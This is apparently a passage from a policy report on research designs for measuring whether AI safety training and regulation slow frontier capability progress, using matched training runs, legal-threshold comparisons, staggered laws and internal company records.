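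Studies that test several languages also need a baseline for each one. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compares each safety-trained model with the version without safety training, separately in every language. Otherwise, researchers might blame safety training for a weakness the model already had in, say, Swahili.

Comparing one pair of models can show only a one-off loss. To find an effect on the rate of progress, a company would have to repeat the comparison for each generation of models. If the extra compute required by safety training rose from 5% to 20%, the delay would grow from about two and a half weeks to nine, again assuming that compute grows by 180% a year.

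### Legal thresholds

Comparing companies just below a legal threshold with companies just above it can sometimes show how a law changes companies' plans, which matched runs can't measure. The comparison works because the two groups are often similar. California's AI law sets one such threshold at $500 million in revenue, and a law can also set one based on training compute.

French labour law provides a model for such a study. A firm with 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, form a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and van Reenen, 2023) followed 182,347 French firms from 1994 to 2007 and used patents to measure their innovation.

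Many firms stayed just under the 50-employee threshold. About three times as many firms had 40 to 45 employees as had 50 to 55. Larger firms were generally more likely to hold patents, but the share with patents dipped just below the threshold.

Firms that stay small might be less inventive for other reasons, so Aghion and colleagues also studied what happened when foreign demand for a firm's exports rose. A firm that already sold cars to China, for example, gained a larger market when Chinese people bought more cars. On average, a market 10% larger led to about 1.1% more patents. Firms with 45 to 49 employees responded significantly less, presumably because growing would put them over the 50-employee threshold.

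Aghion and colleagues estimated that the law reduced innovation across the economy by 5.7%, enough to lower yearly growth from about 1.7% to 1.6%. They found that patenting rose with firm size 94.9% as steeply above the law's size threshold as below it. In their economic model, this ratio equals (1 − τ)², where τ is the cost of the law as a share of profits. That makes τ about 2.6%, which they used in the model to calculate the loss of innovation.

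The 5.7% figure is much less certain than the bunching. The difference between the two slopes is smaller than its standard error, so this comparison alone can't rule out that the law had no effect. In half of Aghion and colleagues' simulations, the loss was below about 1% or above about 10%. The evidence from foreign demand is stronger, but it covers only manufacturers that export, for which the estimated loss was about 14%.

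Firms below the line produced fewer ordinary patents, but the number of important ones, the tenth that later inventors cited most, hardly fell. Aghion and colleagues suggest that a firm near the line has little reason to pursue a small improvement that would take it just over, but may still try for a large one. An AI threshold could similarly discourage minor models without slowing the frontier.

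Researchers would need each developer's revenue, training compute and capability scores over several years. Developers hold these figures, and cloud companies could confirm much of the compute. A cluster of training runs just below a compute threshold would suggest that developers were avoiding the rule that applies above it. Researchers could then check whether developers near the threshold expanded their training less than others did when chips became cheaper.

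The main obstacle is that few companies build frontier models. Each point on the French graph of patenting and firm size combines at least 10,000 firms. If 5% of them hold patents, the standard error is about 0.2 percentage points, but with five firms it would be about 10 points. The frontier companies are also far above any such threshold, so comparing companies near it would mostly measure its effect on smaller challengers.

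Few developers would stay near a compute threshold for long. A developer whose training compute grew steadily by 180% a year would go from 90% of the threshold to the threshold itself in about five weeks. A developer that deliberately stayed below it might make just as much progress by working harder on algorithms and data. Capability scores are therefore needed to tell whether the rule slowed developers down, since bunching just below the threshold would show only that it had changed their behaviour.

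### Laws that start at different dates

The AI laws of the EU, California and New York take effect on different dates, so economists could compare places with and without a new law, as they did for the GDPR. This comparison works when the law affects only one of the places.

Comparing states with and without a safety law fails when one company trains one model for everyone. For example, if a California law slows a company's capability growth from 14 points a year to 12.6, and the company sells the same model in Texas, capability there also grows by 12.6 points. The comparison shows no difference between the states, although the law has reduced growth in both by 1.4 points a year.

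Comparing the United States with China would be only somewhat better, because Chinese developers learn from American models. If half of China's progress depended on American models, the comparison would show only half of the true effect.

Comparing places is more useful for outcomes that differ by place, such as release dates, start-up investment or hospitals' use of AI. Developers record where and when they release each model, and hospitals know when they started using AI. These data could show whether a law slows the spread of AI, which is a separate question from whether it slows progress at the frontier.

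Researchers could also compare companies with different policies. Anthropic, for example, adopted its 14-day waiting period when others had not. But companies choose when to become cautious, as OpenAI did when Astra neared a dangerous level of skill. If they tend to add constraints when progress is fastest, a simple comparison will make the constraints appear to cause the progress.

A government could avoid this by choosing at random which companies must begin a waiting period first, but the evidence would still be weak. With six companies, there are only 20 ways to choose the three that start first. Even if the waiting period had no effect, there would be a 5% chance that those three made the least progress. The companies that started first would also object to the disadvantage.

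### Records kept inside companies

Better evidence could come from records of how companies spend their time and computing power. The independent evaluators that Amodei proposes could collect these records without publishing trade secrets. They would need:

- staff hours spent on safety research, testing and paperwork
- compute used for customers, safety research and capability research
- planned and actual dates for the training, internal use and release of each model
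- the reason for every delay, written down when it happens
- failed training runs, accidents and the time needed to recover from them

Compute is the easiest of these to check. Gan notes that it can be counted and that cloud companies can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. Separating safety research from capability research is harder, because the same project can serve both. In 2023, OpenAI promised to use 20% of the compute it had secured by then to work on aligning superintelligence over the next four years. To check a promise like that, an evaluator would need a definition of safety research that the company couldn't change later.

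Testing time and release delays can also overstate the effect on capability progress. Suppose safety testing takes 20 days, but the company needs 15 days to prepare its servers anyway. If both happen at once, testing delays the release by only 5 days. If the company keeps training its next model during those 5 days, the delay may not slow capability progress at all. Evaluators would therefore need to find out which later work had to wait for the test results.

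Staff explanations of delays may be unreliable too. A company might blame safety rules for a late model because it opposes regulation, or present an engineering failure as a safety pause because it wants to seem responsible. Evaluators could reduce this bias by recording the schedule and the reasons for possible delays before they know how the project turns out.

A company could also run an experiment. When Anthropic's 14-day wait for a new model ends, for example, it could give the model to a randomly chosen half of its research teams and make the other half wait another 14 days. If the model made research 50% faster, the first group would do in those 14 days what would take the second group 21 days. This would test the assumption behind the forecasts of waiting periods without giving anyone access earlier than the safety policy allows. However, teams share code and discoveries, so the second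 group would also benefit from the model, and the experiment would underestimate the speedup.

### Reading the results

The results below would count as evidence only if their margin of error were small enough. With an estimated effect of zero, a margin of 3 points a year would leave a 10% slowdown possible, while a margin of half a point would rule one out.

| Design | Evidence of slowing | Evidence of acceleration | Evidence of no effect |
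|---|---|---|---|
| Matched training runs | The safer model needs more compute to match the other's scores. If the extra share grows with each generation, the rate has slowed too | The safer model needs less compute | Both need the same compute, to within a few per cent, in every generation |
| Legal thresholds | Developers bunch below the line, expand less when chips get cheaper, and improve more slowly | Developers that cross the line start to improve faster than similar ones below it | No bunching, and no change in the pace of improvement at the line |
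| Different start dates | Constrained companies fall further behind the others over time | Constrained companies move ahead of the others | The gap between them doesn't change |
| Internal records | Later research waits for safety work, and the company doesn't make up the time | Safety work prevents failures that would have cost more time than it takes | The time lost and the time saved are about equal |

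Companies could publish the most useful comparison without revealing much. For each new frontier model, a developer could report how much extra compute safety training used, as a percentage, along with the change in harmful answers and in refusals of harmless requests. Competitors would not learn the developer's training budget or methods, and an evaluator inside the company could check the figures against the original test results.
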